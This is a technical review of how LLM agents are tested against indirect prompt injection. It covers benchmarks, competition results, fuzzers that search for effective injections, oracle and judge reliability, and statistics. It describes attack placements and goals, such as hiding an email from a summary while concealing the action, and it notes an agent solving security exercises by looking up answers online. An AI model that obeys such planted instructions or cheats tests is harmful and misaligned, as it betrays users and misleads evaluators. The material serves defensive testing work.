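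Automatic screening is not enough to stop misleading tool descriptions. A simple scanner built by Shaikh and Montaruli rejected only 20 of their 45 attack scenarios and flagged 7.2% of harmless descriptions. Operators who install servers from public marketplaces have good reason to test how their agents respond to misleading definitions before approving each server, though those who write every tool in-house can reasonably give these tests low priority.

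## Testing how agents handle adversarial tool outputs

An operator who writes every tool can trust their definitions, but the tools may still return text written by strangers. To test how an agent handles such text, a tester plants instructions in a tool's output and checks whether the agent carries them out.

### How a field can carry instructions

*AgentVigil* (Wang, Siu et al., 2025) describes a user who asks an agent to find a screen protector on a shopping site and list the reviewers who mention fingerprint resistance. The agent has to read the reviews to do this, and any customer can write one. In a test on a local copy of the site, a planted review sent the agent to a web address chosen by the attacker.

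Tools often return such text in a structured format like JSON, with the review as the value of one named field. In an ordinary program, this structure keeps the review from doing anything, because a parser uses the quotation marks to find where the value begins and ends, and the program then stores or displays it. A language model instead receives the field names, the quotation marks and the review as one long text, together with the user's request and the developer's instructions, and all of this influences what it writes next. The quotation marks indicate that the words inside came from somewhere else, but nothing forces the model to treat those words only as information.

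Developers train models to resist instructions in tool outputs, but this resistance is a learned tendency rather than a rule that software enforces. Even explicitly marking tool outputs has a limited effect. Wang and colleagues tested a set-up that put special delimiters around every tool output and told OpenAI's o3-mini model to prioritize the user's instructions. Hand-written injections still succeeded 36% of the time, compared with 38% without the delimiters. The success rate of the researchers' own, stronger injections fell from 71% to 49%.

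A field's name doesn't limit what an attacker can write in it either. In *NetInjectBench*, Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues (2026) tested agents that help run computer networks and read tickets, alerts, logs and chat messages. In some scenarios, the text included a claim that someone had approved a configuration change, although only a separate record could confirm an approval. Without defences, three small models chose an unsafe tool call in 82.5% of 240 attack runs. The test shows how easily an ordinary work record can carry an attack, although results from models this small are poor evidence about leading commercial ones.

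An output can also mislead an agent with false data and no instruction at all, which calls for a different scoring rule.

### Two benchmarks from 2024

InjecAgent and AgentDojo, both published in 2024, influenced many later tests. InjecAgent has 1,054 test cases. Rashidi (2026) explains in *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* that InjecAgent places the injection in the result of the agent's first tool call. An attack succeeds only if the attacker's target, such as an email address, appears in the arguments of a real tool call, so mentioning the address in a reply doesn't count. GPT-4 followed the injected instructions in 24% of cases.

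AgentDojo simulates four settings: office work, Slack messages, travel booking and banking. It has 97 user tasks, such as adding an event to a calendar, and a separate list of attackers' goals, such as obtaining the user's credit card details. Some of the simulated data, including emails and web pages, contains placeholders that the tester fills with injections before giving the agent a user task. After the agent runs, a program inspects the environment to see whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it reached the attacker's goal.

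In 2025, Wang and colleagues found that AgentDojo's hand-written injections succeeded on 38% of tasks with o3-mini, 22% with GPT-4o and 12% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both benchmarks are public, so a new model's low score may partly reflect training on their attacks.

### The 2026 public competition

A public competition avoids this problem by paying people to write new attacks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) reports on one hosted by the security company Gray Swan, with a prize pool of $40,000. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 attempts succeeded. The competition had 41 scenarios of three kinds.

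| Type of agent | Scenarios | Where the injection went | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 18 | Fields such as "message" or "review" in a tool's result | 4.82% |
| Computer use | 8 | Sidebars, adverts and other parts of a web page | 3.13% |
| Coding | 15 | Comments, configuration files and descriptions of proposed code changes | 2.51% |

The success rates leave out four scenarios from a trial round.

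Each scenario began partway through a conversation. The user had made an ordinary request, the agent had called some tools, and the latest outside content contained one gap for the participant to fill. Participants could see the whole conversation and the exact action they had to cause, including any arguments. They could see which tools the agent had used, but not the full tool definitions. The agent then had one turn to respond, in which it could make several tool calls. In one scenario, the user asked about urgent emails and the gap was in the body of a marketing email. To succeed, the participant had to make the agent mark an email about an important deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

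In 32 scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and its reply gave no sign of it. A program checked the action, and a language model checked the reply. Seven other scenarios used only the program, and two used only the language model.

Requiring concealment lowers the success rates considerably. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but only about 53% of those also passed the check on its reply, which gives the reported rate of 8.5%. The 16% figure is more relevant to operators whose agents run unattended, because there may be no user reading the replies.

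### How the models compared

Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Rates were also low for the other Claude models, Sonnet 4.5 (1.0%) and Haiku 4.5 (1.3%), and OpenAI's GPT-5 models resisted attacks comparatively well. Kimi K2's rate was 4.8%. Participants successfully attacked Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scored scenarios and Opus 4.5 in 13.

A model's general ability was a poor guide to its resistance. Success rates correlated only weakly with scores on a test of difficult science questions (*r* = −0.31), and with 13 models the correlation could easily be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar science scores but very different success rates.

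A success rate of 0.5% is less reassuring than it sounds because it averages over every attempt by beginners and experts alike. It also counts early drafts as failures, since participants submitted only about a quarter of their attempts for judging. Successes accumulated at a fairly steady pace throughout the competition, so persistence helped. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance, an attacker with 200 attempts would succeed at least once about 63% of the time (1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63).

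Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound because real attackers rarely see the conversation or know exactly which tool call to target. Their point about attackers' knowledge is convincing, but a skilled attacker could still do much better than the average participant. Deployed products may also be harder to attack than the models in the competition, which ran without the vendors' extra filters and mostly without extended reasoning.

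Anthropic, whose models had the lowest rates, proposed the competition and commented on its design. But participants didn't know which model they were attacking, which makes bias in their choice of targets less likely.

### Whether an attack on one model works on others

Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. They did not run the computer-use attacks on models without image support.

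| Model | Reruns that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 53% |
| Amazon Nova 1 Premier | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45% |
| Kimi K2, without extended reasoning | 35% |
| Kimi K2, with extended reasoning | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5% |

These rates are much higher than in the competition because every attack had already worked at least once.

Attacks carried over well from resistant models to weak ones but poorly in the other direction. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. A tester therefore learns little about a strong model from seeing it resist injections developed on a cheap, weak one.

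The 2,679 attacks use far fewer distinct ideas. One participant wrote 63 nearly identical attacks that together worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Participants could also adapt a successful attack from one model to another, which may make transfer between models look easier than it would be for attackers working separately.

Many attacks that had succeeded against a model failed when the researchers repeated them on the same model. The competition ran each attack only once per model, so some successes were partly luck, and some failed attacks might have worked on a second try.

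### Newer models on similar attacks

The competition's models are now more than one generation old. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published in September for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, reports results from an updated version of the benchmark. Gray Swan selected 1,804 attacks that transfer well between models and tested them in 37 scenarios. The table gives the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once within a given number of attempts.

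| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

After 15 attempts, the attack success rate was 9.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another company, and between 24% and 53% for most others. In the tool-use scenarios, Fable 5.1's rate was 0.0% after 15 attempts. Most of the successful attacks on Fable 5.1 involved computer use.

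Gray Swan ran these tests, but the results are not fully comparable between companies. The other companies' models ran on their public services, which may include extra safeguards. Anthropic's models ran without its protections against prompt injection but with other safety filters on. In 23% of runs, a filter for cybersecurity or biology flagged a request to Fable 5.1, and an older Claude model answered instead. The score therefore describes the combination that customers use, not Fable 5.1 alone.

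Companies' own tests are even harder to compare. VentureBeat found that Anthropic publishes results from outside attackers and from its own browser test, while OpenAI publishes an internal test of connectors, which link its models to outside services. A low attack success rate on one of these tests is no reason to expect a low rate on another.

### Which fields are most dangerous

There is little evidence on whether the field an agent works in affects how it handles adversarial tool outputs. Dziemian and colleagues break down their main results by model, type of agent and attack strategy, but not by field. Tool-use agents did worse than coding agents, but possibly for reasons unrelated to field. The tasks differed, and the coding conversations came from real sessions, which the researchers suspect resemble the models' safety training more closely.

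Rashidi planted injections in the results of calendar, email, file and other tools. Each category had only four scenarios, so the differences between categories could easily be chance, and they reflect the attacker's goal as well as the tool. Neither study put the same text under different field names, so they can't show whether a model is more likely to follow injected text in a field called "system_note" than in one called "review".

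Without such evidence, it is safer to choose which fields to test by who can write to them and how much text they accept. Testers shouldn't skip a field just because its name sounds harmless.

### Where in a run the agent meets the injection

An attacker who controls one data source usually can't choose when the agent will read it. In a May 2026 study, Rashidi tested whether the timing matters. Each of the study's 20 scenarios has a request that the agent can fulfil by calling three tools in order. Rashidi moved the injection from the first tool's result to later ones and ran each scenario once per position with GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024.

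| Position of the injected result | Agent obeyed | Agent reached it but did not obey | Agent never reached it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| Second | 4 | 3 | 13 |
| Third | 2 | 5 | 13 |
| Fourth | 0 | 4 | 16 |
| Fifth | 0 | 1 | 19 |

The injection success rate fell from 60% at the first position to 20% at the second and 10% at the third. Rashidi explains that this was mainly because the agent often answered the user after one or two calls and never saw the injection, so the drop does not show that the model became more careful as the run went on. In one scenario, a user asked about the week's meetings. The agent found them in the calendar and stopped, so an injection in the contacts tool had no effect.

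Among the runs that reached the injection, the agent obeyed in 12 of 18 at the first position (67%), 4 of 7 at the second (57%) and 2 of 7 at the third (29%). Counting only these runs removes most of the apparent drop between the first two positions, and seven runs are too few to conclude much about the third. The fourth and fifth positions provide almost no evidence about the effect of position, because no scenario needed more than three tools.

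Rashidi also points out that 67% of all successes came from the first result and suggests that cleaning only that result would be a low-overhead defence. This would be risky for an agent with longer tasks, since it may have to read many results before finishing.

Claude Haiku 4.5 obeyed no injections at any position. At the first position, however, it called no tools in nine of the 20 runs, so at most 11 runs tested its resistance. A model that obeyed one injection in five would still obey none in 11 runs about 9% of the time (0.8¹¹ ≈ 0.09).

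Limiting the number of steps made almost no difference. At the first position, the success rate with GPT-4o-mini was 60% with a limit of three or five steps and 65% with a limit of seven. The wording of the injection may matter more. A plainly worded injection succeeded in 25% of runs, and the most effective of the four styles succeeded in 75%. However, with 20 runs per style, none of Rashidi's comparisons reached statistical significance.

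For each run, a tester should record whether the agent read the injected result, then calculate the attack's success rate both over all runs and over only the runs in which the agent read it. The first rate better indicates how often the attack would work in that task, and the second better measures the model's resistance. Anthropic's browser test uses only environments in which the model always encounters the attack, so the two rates are the same.

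### Why fixed test strings understate risk

A fixed set of injections tests an agent only against prewritten wording, but an attacker whose first attempt fails can reword it and try again. Anthropic warns that fixed sets can create a false sense of security.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that no attack on Claude Opus 5 had succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, and that the success rate on Gray Swan's benchmark was 2.0% after 15 attempts. In Anthropic's September results, the success rate for the same model was 4.8% on a benchmark with nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks. Other changes to the test may explain part of the increase.

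An adaptive attacker makes a much bigger difference. Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, improves with practice. It made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios, and Gray Swan later repeated the test with a version trained longer on more varied attacks. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded against models using extended reasoning but no special protection against injection.

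| Model | Earlier Shade | Stronger Shade |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.7% | 90.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.3% | 56.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.7% | 86.9% |

The stronger attacker changed the ranking as well as the rates. In earlier results, Opus 5 had seemed more than three times as resistant as Fable 5, but it then did slightly worse than Fable 5. The earlier results therefore gave buyers little reason to feel safer choosing one model over the other.

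These rates are higher than most real attackers could expect, because Gray Swan trained Shade on the same 40 scenarios it used in the test. Anthropic's products also inspect tool outputs for injections before the model acts on them, which cut Fable 5.1's rate from 56.9% to 12.8%. With this inspection, at least one attempt still succeeded in 36 of the 40 scenarios.

In the stronger test, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered about 64% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1. All the successful attacks were among those requests, and none were among the 2,826 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. This is encouraging, but the safety filter had already diverted the requests it flagged as risky, so the rest may have been easier to resist. Reviewers should check which model answered each request, because it may not be the one named in the results table.

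### How AgentVigil chooses what to try next

A fuzzer can search for injections by altering seeds and placing them in a tool's output, but each run often yields only success or failure. If all the early attempts fail, these results don't distinguish promising injections from hopeless ones, and the search becomes little better than random.

Wang and colleagues' fuzzer, AgentVigil, tries each injection on many tasks to get more information. An injection's score combines the share of tasks on which it succeeds with a bonus for tasks on which no earlier injection has succeeded. An injection that rarely works can therefore still score well if it succeeds on tasks where all earlier ones failed.

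AgentVigil arranges its injections in a tree that records which one came from which. It chooses the next one with a rule called UCB1, which balances injections that have done well against those it has hardly tried. In its standard form, the rule picks the injection with the highest value of:

*U* = *s* + √(2 ln *N* / *n*)

Here *s* is the injection's score, *n* is the number of times the fuzzer has visited it, and *N* is the total number of visits. Suppose one injection has a score of 0.6 after 20 visits and another has 0.4 after two, so *N* is 22. Their values are about 1.16 and 2.16, so the fuzzer picks the second, despite its lower score. As the fuzzer visits the second injection more, its bonus shrinks and its score matters more. Each visit also counts towards the injection's ancestors in the tree, which steers the search away from branches that the fuzzer has already explored thoroughly.

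In AgentVigil's main test, its starting collection of seed injections contributed more than its search. On AgentDojo with o3-mini, the benchmark's hand-written injections succeeded on 38% of tasks, the starting collection on 63%, and the collection after the search on 71%. The starting collection accounted for 25 of the 33 percentage points gained. The search ran for only ten rounds of three new injections each. In a second test, on web agents with GPT-4o, the rates were 36%, 54% and 70%, and the search accounted for nearly half of the gain. *CoDeL* (2026), a defence paper that builds on AgentVigil, also begins with 20 hand-written seeds so that its search doesn't start from an empty tree.

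Wang and colleagues then took the five best injections from the AgentDojo search and tried them on 173 tasks that the search hadn't used.

| Model | AgentDojo's hand-written injections | AgentVigil's injections |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 34% | 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 28% | 43% |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 19% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8% | 4% |

AgentVigil's injections worked well on new tasks with o3-mini, the model it had searched against, but did worse than hand-written ones with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A tester who reuses injections found by searching against one model may therefore underestimate the risk with another.

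### Using the sequence of tool calls as coverage

AgentVigil's only feedback is whether each attack succeeded. VeriGrey, the fuzzer by Zhang and colleagues discussed earlier, also uses the agent's tool calls. Suppose the attacker wants the agent to read a secret file and upload it. The attack fails if the agent ignores the injection, and it also fails if the agent reads the file but doesn't upload it. The second run is a much better place to continue the search, and its tool calls distinguish it from the first.

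VeriGrey compares each run's sequence of calls with those it has already seen. If the sequence is new, it keeps the injection as a seed. It then decides how many variants to make from that seed by adding one for each of three things:

- a tool that no earlier run called
- a new step from one tool to another
- a new sequence as a whole.

If all earlier runs called a search tool and then a file reader, a run that went on to call a web-fetching tool would get three variants. A run that called the same two tools in reverse order would get two, because it has a new step and a new sequence but no new tool.

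When an agent does something new, it may have found another way to do the user's task rather than moved closer to the attacker's goal. VeriGrey's records also include each call's arguments, so a slightly different email might make a familiar sequence count as new. This kind of coverage is useful for guiding a search, but a large number of sequences without a successful attack is only modest evidence that an agent is safe.

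Zhang and colleagues tested VeriGrey on all 97 AgentDojo user tasks, running the agent up to 100 times per task. The rates below are the share of attackers' goals that the agent carried out at least once.

| Model | Comparison fuzzer | VeriGrey | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37.7% | 70.7% | 33.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.8% | 47.4% | 10.6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 67.6% | 81.7% | 14.1 |

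The paper's abstract describes the gain with GPT-4.1 as 33%, but it is 33 percentage points, so VeriGrey reached nearly twice as many goals. AgentVigil's code wasn't public at the time, so Zhang and colleagues wrote a simpler fuzzer for the comparison, which altered each seed once instead of choosing seeds by their results. The experiment therefore doesn't show that VeriGrey is better than AgentVigil.

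The results also can't be used to rank the three models by safety, because each model wrote the injections used to test it. The low rate for Gemini 2.5 Flash might mean that it is hard to attack or that it writes weak injections.

When Zhang and colleagues switched off the feedback from tool calls, the rate with GPT-4.1 fell 11.1 points, from 70.7% to 59.6%. VeriGrey's rewriting of injections contributed more than the feedback did. Removing the feedback halved the rate for the hardest goals, from 43.3% to 21.6%, but lowered it only from 88.1% to 79.1% for the easiest. Hard goals tend to need more steps, which gives the fuzzer more partial successes to build on. A tester with limited time can reasonably skip this feedback for a goal that takes a single call, but should record tool sequences when the attacker would need several calls.

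## Deciding what a test result shows

Every result in the earlier sections depends on the oracle used to judge it. A wrong oracle can mark correct behaviour as a failure or miss a fault, so testers need to check their oracles as well as their agents, as *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) points out.

### Five kinds of oracle

| Oracle | Faults it detects | Faults it misses | Common false alarms |
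|---|---|---|---|
| Crash or server error | Input the program can't handle | Harmful calls that return normally | Missing logins and other problems with the test set-up |
| Schema violation | Values with the wrong type, range or structure | False or dangerous values that fit the schema | Good data checked against a wrong or outdated schema |
| Observed operation | Forbidden file, network or command operations | Operations that no recorder covers, and flaws that cause no operation | Tools doing the job they exist to do |
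| Final state | Wrong or harmful changes that remain at the end | Forbidden steps on the way to a correct result, and leaks that change nothing | Correct results that differ from the reference, and a badly reset environment |
| Judgement by a language model | Faults of meaning, such as a promise with no basis | Anything outside the text it receives, and some things in it | Unusual but correct behaviour |

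Ananto and colleagues confirmed 253 bugs, none of which needs to cause a crash, so a tester watching only for crashes could have missed them all. In 326 of their 508 candidate bugs, ToFu detected the dangerous operation itself or found hostile text unchanged in the tool's output. In the other 182, the tool reported success on input it should have refused. About one in five candidates proved harmless on review. Recorders alone would have found only 87 of the 436 candidates in one full run, mainly because they don't work on JavaScript servers.

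A check on the final state, which AgentDojo uses, is harder to fool than a check on the agent's reply, but it doesn't show how the agent got there. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) built a simulated support desk where the agent must confirm that an order is eligible before refunding it. The refund tool works even if the agent skips this step, so the final state is still correct if the customer was owed a full refund. Mohammadi created 300 faulty runs by changing one step in a correct run. In 175 of them, the case still ended with the right refund or referral, so a check on the final state would have missed the fault.

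An agent can also reach the correct final state by cheating. NIST, the US standards institute, examined agents' attempts at Cybench, a set of 40 security exercises in which the agent must find a hidden string. It found three cases in which OpenAI's GPT-5 solved an exercise by looking up the solution online. A program that checks only the submitted string would count these as successes.

### Testing the oracle

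*When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (Chen, 2026) shows that a final-state check can go badly wrong. τ-bench, a widely used benchmark of simulated customer service, compares the database after an agent's run with the one a reference solution would produce. To compute the reference result, its scoring function resets the database and runs the reference solution on it. The function returns the correct score but never restores the agent's version. Chen's own test program scored each run again after the session had ended, so it compared the reference solution's result with itself.

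Over 4,320 runs, the program recorded 4,194 database matches. When Chen replayed the agents' tool calls on a clean database, only 2,883 matched. The overall success rate, which also depends on the agent's replies, fell from 94.3% to 65.5%. Each agent's rate fell by 24 to 34 percentage points, and a different agent ranked first. Chen attributes the difference to the combination of the benchmark's side effect and the second scoring, and doesn't suggest that τ-bench's own program inflates scores.

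A few simple checks can expose such errors. The oracle must fail a run that accomplishes nothing and pass the reference solution. Scoring the same run twice must give the same verdict and leave the data unchanged. Chen planted seven kinds of defect in scoring functions to test a set of eight checks like these. The checks detected all seven kinds and 54 of 57 individual cases. Chen couldn't apply the checks to a second benchmark because its software didn't provide what they require.

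### Language models as judges

Mohammadi also tested judges on the 300 faulty runs and 100 correct ones. The main judge was a 14-billion-parameter model, small by current standards. At first it received only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. Four of the six types of fault left the reply unchanged from the correct run, so the judge had no evidence of them. It still flagged between 34% and 76% of these faults, depending on the type.

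The explanation is that it flagged the corresponding correct runs just as often. Mohammadi therefore recommends a paired measure:

Δ = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their correct originals flagged

For those four types, Δ was zero. When the same model received every step and an instruction to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of the 100 correct runs.

Even then, the judge rarely noticed a false promise in the reply. Mohammadi added one of four invented sentences to otherwise correct replies. The judge caught one of these sentences all eight times it appeared, but caught the other three only once in 42 runs. A smaller model caught 99% of the faults, but its verdicts were worthless because it flagged 397 of the 400 runs, including every correct one.

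Asking a judge several times helps with some of these errors. *LogicHunter* (2026), which tests the software frameworks behind agents, notes that models tend to label any unexpected behaviour a defect, so it raises an alarm only if four separate sessions agree. This can remove random false alarms, but it can't catch a defect that the model misses every time. In Mohammadi's experiment, a majority vote of three took three times as long as a single verdict and brought no measurable gain.

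A judge can also make one system look safer than another when they are equally safe. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the expected result as:

measured rate = *t* × *α* + *f* × (1 − *α*)

Here *α* is the true attack success rate, *t* is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and *f* is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Suppose *α* is 50% on two systems. If *t* is 76% and *f* is 16% on the first, and *t* is 90% and *f* is 30% on the second, the judge is right 80% of the time on both, but the measured success rates are 46% and 60%. A tester who compares systems needs to check a sample of verdicts by hand for each one, because the judge's overall accuracy can be the same even when *t* and *f* differ.

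### Whether the agent could have known better

An agent that acts on false data may have ignored a warning, or it may have had no reason to doubt the data. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tries to tell these cases apart. It puts false information into tool results in τ-bench's shop and airline settings, then records whether the agent relied on that information and when contrary evidence appeared.

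Let *T*ₑ be the point at which the agent has received enough evidence to contradict the false information. Let *T*ₛ be the point at which it first uses the affected fact, rightly or wrongly, in a message or tool call. Each run then falls under one of three timing conditions:

- **Before use** (*T*ₑ < *T*ₛ): the evidence appears before the agent first uses the fact.
- **Late** (*T*ₛ < *T*ₑ < ∞): the evidence appears only afterwards.
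- **Absent** (*T*ₑ = ∞): the evidence never appears in the run.

The benchmark has 120 cases, 30 for each of four kinds of false information. In every case, an agent could have found the evidence in time with its normal tools if it made the right calls. He and colleagues tested five agents, each built on a different model, in 1,191 runs. Their main analysis takes the first run for each agent and case, which leaves 531 runs with a known timing.

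| False information | Where the evidence is | Before use | Late | Absent | Agent relied on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return flight dated too early | Same tool result | 149 | 0 | 0 | 149 of 149 |
| Wrong type of payment | Same tool result | 150 | 0 | 0 | 89 of 150 |
| Wrong option for an ordered item | Product record | 40 | 49 | 2 | 47 of 58 |
| Report that a booking changed when it didn't | The booking itself | 57 | 27 | 57 | 101 of 141 |

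The 58 in the third row excludes control cases, among others.

The paper's abstract reports 44 runs in which the agent relied on the false information and contrary evidence appeared at some point. Only 17 of them had the evidence before first use, and 27 had it afterwards. These 44 runs all come from the last row of the table, not from the full 1,191. The row supports three different claims:

| Claim about the false booking reports | Count |
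|---|---|
| The agent relied on the report | 101 of 141 runs (72%) |
| The agent relied on it, and contrary evidence appeared before or after | 44 of 141 runs (31%) |
| The agent relied on it although contrary evidence had already appeared | 17 of the 57 runs with timely evidence (30%) |

Citing the 72% as the rate at which agents ignore evidence would overstate that rate by more than a factor of two. The agent relied on the report in all 84 runs without timely evidence. Those runs show that the agents didn't check the booking first, which is a different weakness from ignoring evidence they had read.

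The 30% is also a poor guide to agents in general, because two of the five agents account for 54 of the 57 runs with timely evidence. The agent built on DeepSeek's V4 Pro had no such runs, so its results don't show how it would respond to timely evidence. The timing condition can also change when the same agent repeats the same case, as it did in 11 of 89 groups of repeated runs.

He and colleagues caution that comparing the timing conditions doesn't prove cause and effect, since an agent that checks more may also be more careful in other ways. In a paired experiment, they removed a cue that prompted agents to reread the booking. Runs with timely evidence fell from 54 to 0 out of 115, and runs in which the agent relied on the false report rose from 76 to 115. Removing the cue clearly changed the results, but the experiment can't show that the evidence alone made the difference.

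In 26 of the 27 late runs, the agent had stopped endorsing the false report by the end. It still endorsed the report in 14 of the 17 runs where it had seen the evidence before using the report. An agent that changes its mind doesn't undo a message it has sent or a booking it has made, so a claim that it repaired the damage needs evidence from the outside system.

In SSCBench, He and colleagues also compare automatic oracles with human judgments. Three people independently reviewed 120 runs with false information, and a fourth settled disagreements. The comparison also includes 40 runs without false information as controls. Some totals are smaller because a method gave no verdict.

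| Oracle | Share of reliance detected | False alarms when the agent did not rely on the false information | False alarms on clean runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schema validator | 0% | 0 of 32 | 0 of 40 |
| Language model | 56% | 15 of 22 | 3 of 39 |
| Language model that also receives the rule for what would contradict the false information | 83% | 16 of 20 | 5 of 32 |
| Rules derived from clean databases | 84% | 29 of 32 | 0 of 40 |

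The schema validator detected nothing because the false values were all schema-valid. The other methods seldom raised an alarm on clean runs, but they raised one in most runs where false information was present and the agent did not rely on it. They mostly detected the planted fault, not the agent's response to it. A tester who measured them only against clean runs would miss this problem.

### Where an argument's value came from

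A call log lists, in order, what each tool returned and which arguments the model then sent, but it doesn't link an argument to its source. On Mohammadi's support desk, the authorised refund equals the order total when an order qualifies for a full refund. If the agent refunds that amount, the log doesn't show which of the two figures it used. Searching the log for matching text wouldn't settle the question, and it would find no match if the model had reworded or calculated the value.

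In a security test, an email address may appear both in the user's request and in a stranger's message. If the agent sends a document to that address, it could be doing what the user wanted or following an injected instruction.

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes traces, which record what happened in a run, from provenance, which also records how the pieces of the run relate. The paper represents a run as a graph whose nodes are pieces of information, such as a tool's output or a single generated argument, and steps, such as a tool call. Each link has a type that shows whether one node influenced another or supports it. For example, a false item in an agent's memory can cause an action without supporting it. If an agent issues a refund, a provenance record could show that the amount is linked to the order total but not to an eligibility check.

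The links are hard to establish because software can record exactly which tool returned a value, but there is no comparable record of how the model got from everything it had read to one argument. A distinctive test value, such as the one AgentFuzz inserts, is unlikely to appear in an argument by coincidence, so finding it there shows that the text travelled from the source to the argument. This method won't detect text that influenced the model without being copied. Wang and colleagues call a link "candidate" when content may have contributed to a claim but nobody has established that it supports the claim.

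A provenance record should also state how each link arose and whether anything protects the record from later changes. A link that a model inferred afterwards deserves less trust than one that software recorded during the run. Wang and colleagues reviewed 71 works and found that few reported tamper-evident records. No benchmark in their catalogue tests the complete chain from source to outcome.

### What repeated attempts show

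An attack that works 2% of the time will often fail throughout a short test. If each attempt has the same chance *p* and the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With a 2% chance and 100 attempts, this is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87, or 87%.

Similar arithmetic shows how little a clean record proves. Suppose 300 independent attempts all fail. The usual upper limit is the value of *p* at which this would happen only 5% of the time:

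(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.01

If all 300 attempts fail, the tester can be 95% confident that the success rate is no more than about 1%. (Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives nearly the same answer.) But an attacker with a 1% chance per attempt would still have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. A test of 300 attempts is therefore too small to reassure the operator of a public service that lets attackers try repeatedly.

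The same caution applies to judges. Mohammadi's step-checking judge raised no false alarms on 100 correct runs, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6%, the upper limit of a two-sided interval (slightly wider than the calculation above). If only 5% of an agent's runs were faulty, about 45% of the judge's alarms would be false at that rate.

These formulas fail when attempts aren't independent or their chances of success differ. An average success rate of 2% could mean that the attack has a 2% chance of working on every task, in which case 100 attempts per task would break about 87% of tasks. It could also mean that the attack always works on 2% of tasks and never on the rest, in which case 100 attempts per task would still break only 2%.

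Real results fall between these extremes. Weights & Biases' *US AISI's findings on agent hijacking evaluations* describes a test by NIST's AI safety institute in which repeating attacks raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. If every task had carried the same 57% chance, a second independent attempt alone would have raised the rate to about 82%. So some tasks were probably much harder to attack than others.

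Near-copies of an attack provide fewer independent results than the number of attempts suggests. Suppose the 300 failed attempts were 30 attacks run ten times each, and all ten runs of an attack always gave the same result. The test would then contain only 30 independent results, and the upper limit would rise from 1% to about 9.5%. Ahmed and Abbas, for example, report 10,200 runs but only 180 distinct requests. Attempts also stop being independent when an attacker learns from each failure, because the chance of success may rise during the test.

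### Why counts from different studies don't compare

Suppose ten tools on one server share a function that lacks an input check, and a fuzzer triggers the fault 1,000 times. That is one server, ten tools, one bug and 1,000 failing runs. These counts have no fixed ratio, because another server might have ten separate bugs in a single tool. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) counts 1,856 tools and 53 vulnerabilities, but dividing the second number by the first wouldn't give the share of vulnerable tools. Ananto and colleagues decline to rank ToFu against other scanners in a single table for a similar reason.

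Fuzzing research shows that many crashing inputs can come from a few bugs. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (Klees et al., 2018) reviewed 32 papers and found problems in every evaluation. Many of the papers counted "unique" crashing inputs, using an automatic rule to discard duplicates. Klees and colleagues fuzzed one program, collected 57,142 such inputs, and ran them on later versions to see which repairs stopped the crashes. Nine repairs stopped nearly all of them.

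This changed the comparison between two fuzzers, AFL and its successor AFLFast. AFLFast found far more crashing inputs on that program, a difference much too large to be chance. It found only slightly more actual bugs, and that difference could have been chance (*p* = 0.066, where researchers usually require less than 0.05).

Single runs were misleading too. On another program, one run of AFL found about 1,200 crashing inputs and one run of AFLFast found about 800. But over 30 runs, the median was about 400 for AFL and 1,250 for AFLFast. With a different set of starting files, AFLFast was ahead after six hours, but AFL was ahead after 24. Klees and colleagues recommend doing many runs of at least 24 hours each, using several sets of starting files, applying a statistical test, and counting known bugs instead of crashes. The number of runs was missing from 17 of the 32 papers.

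*SoK* (2024), a review of 150 fuzzing papers from 2018 to 2023, found that many still disregarded guidance on statistical tests. That guidance applies equally to tools for testing agents, since three identical runs of ToFu found noticeably different sets of bugs.

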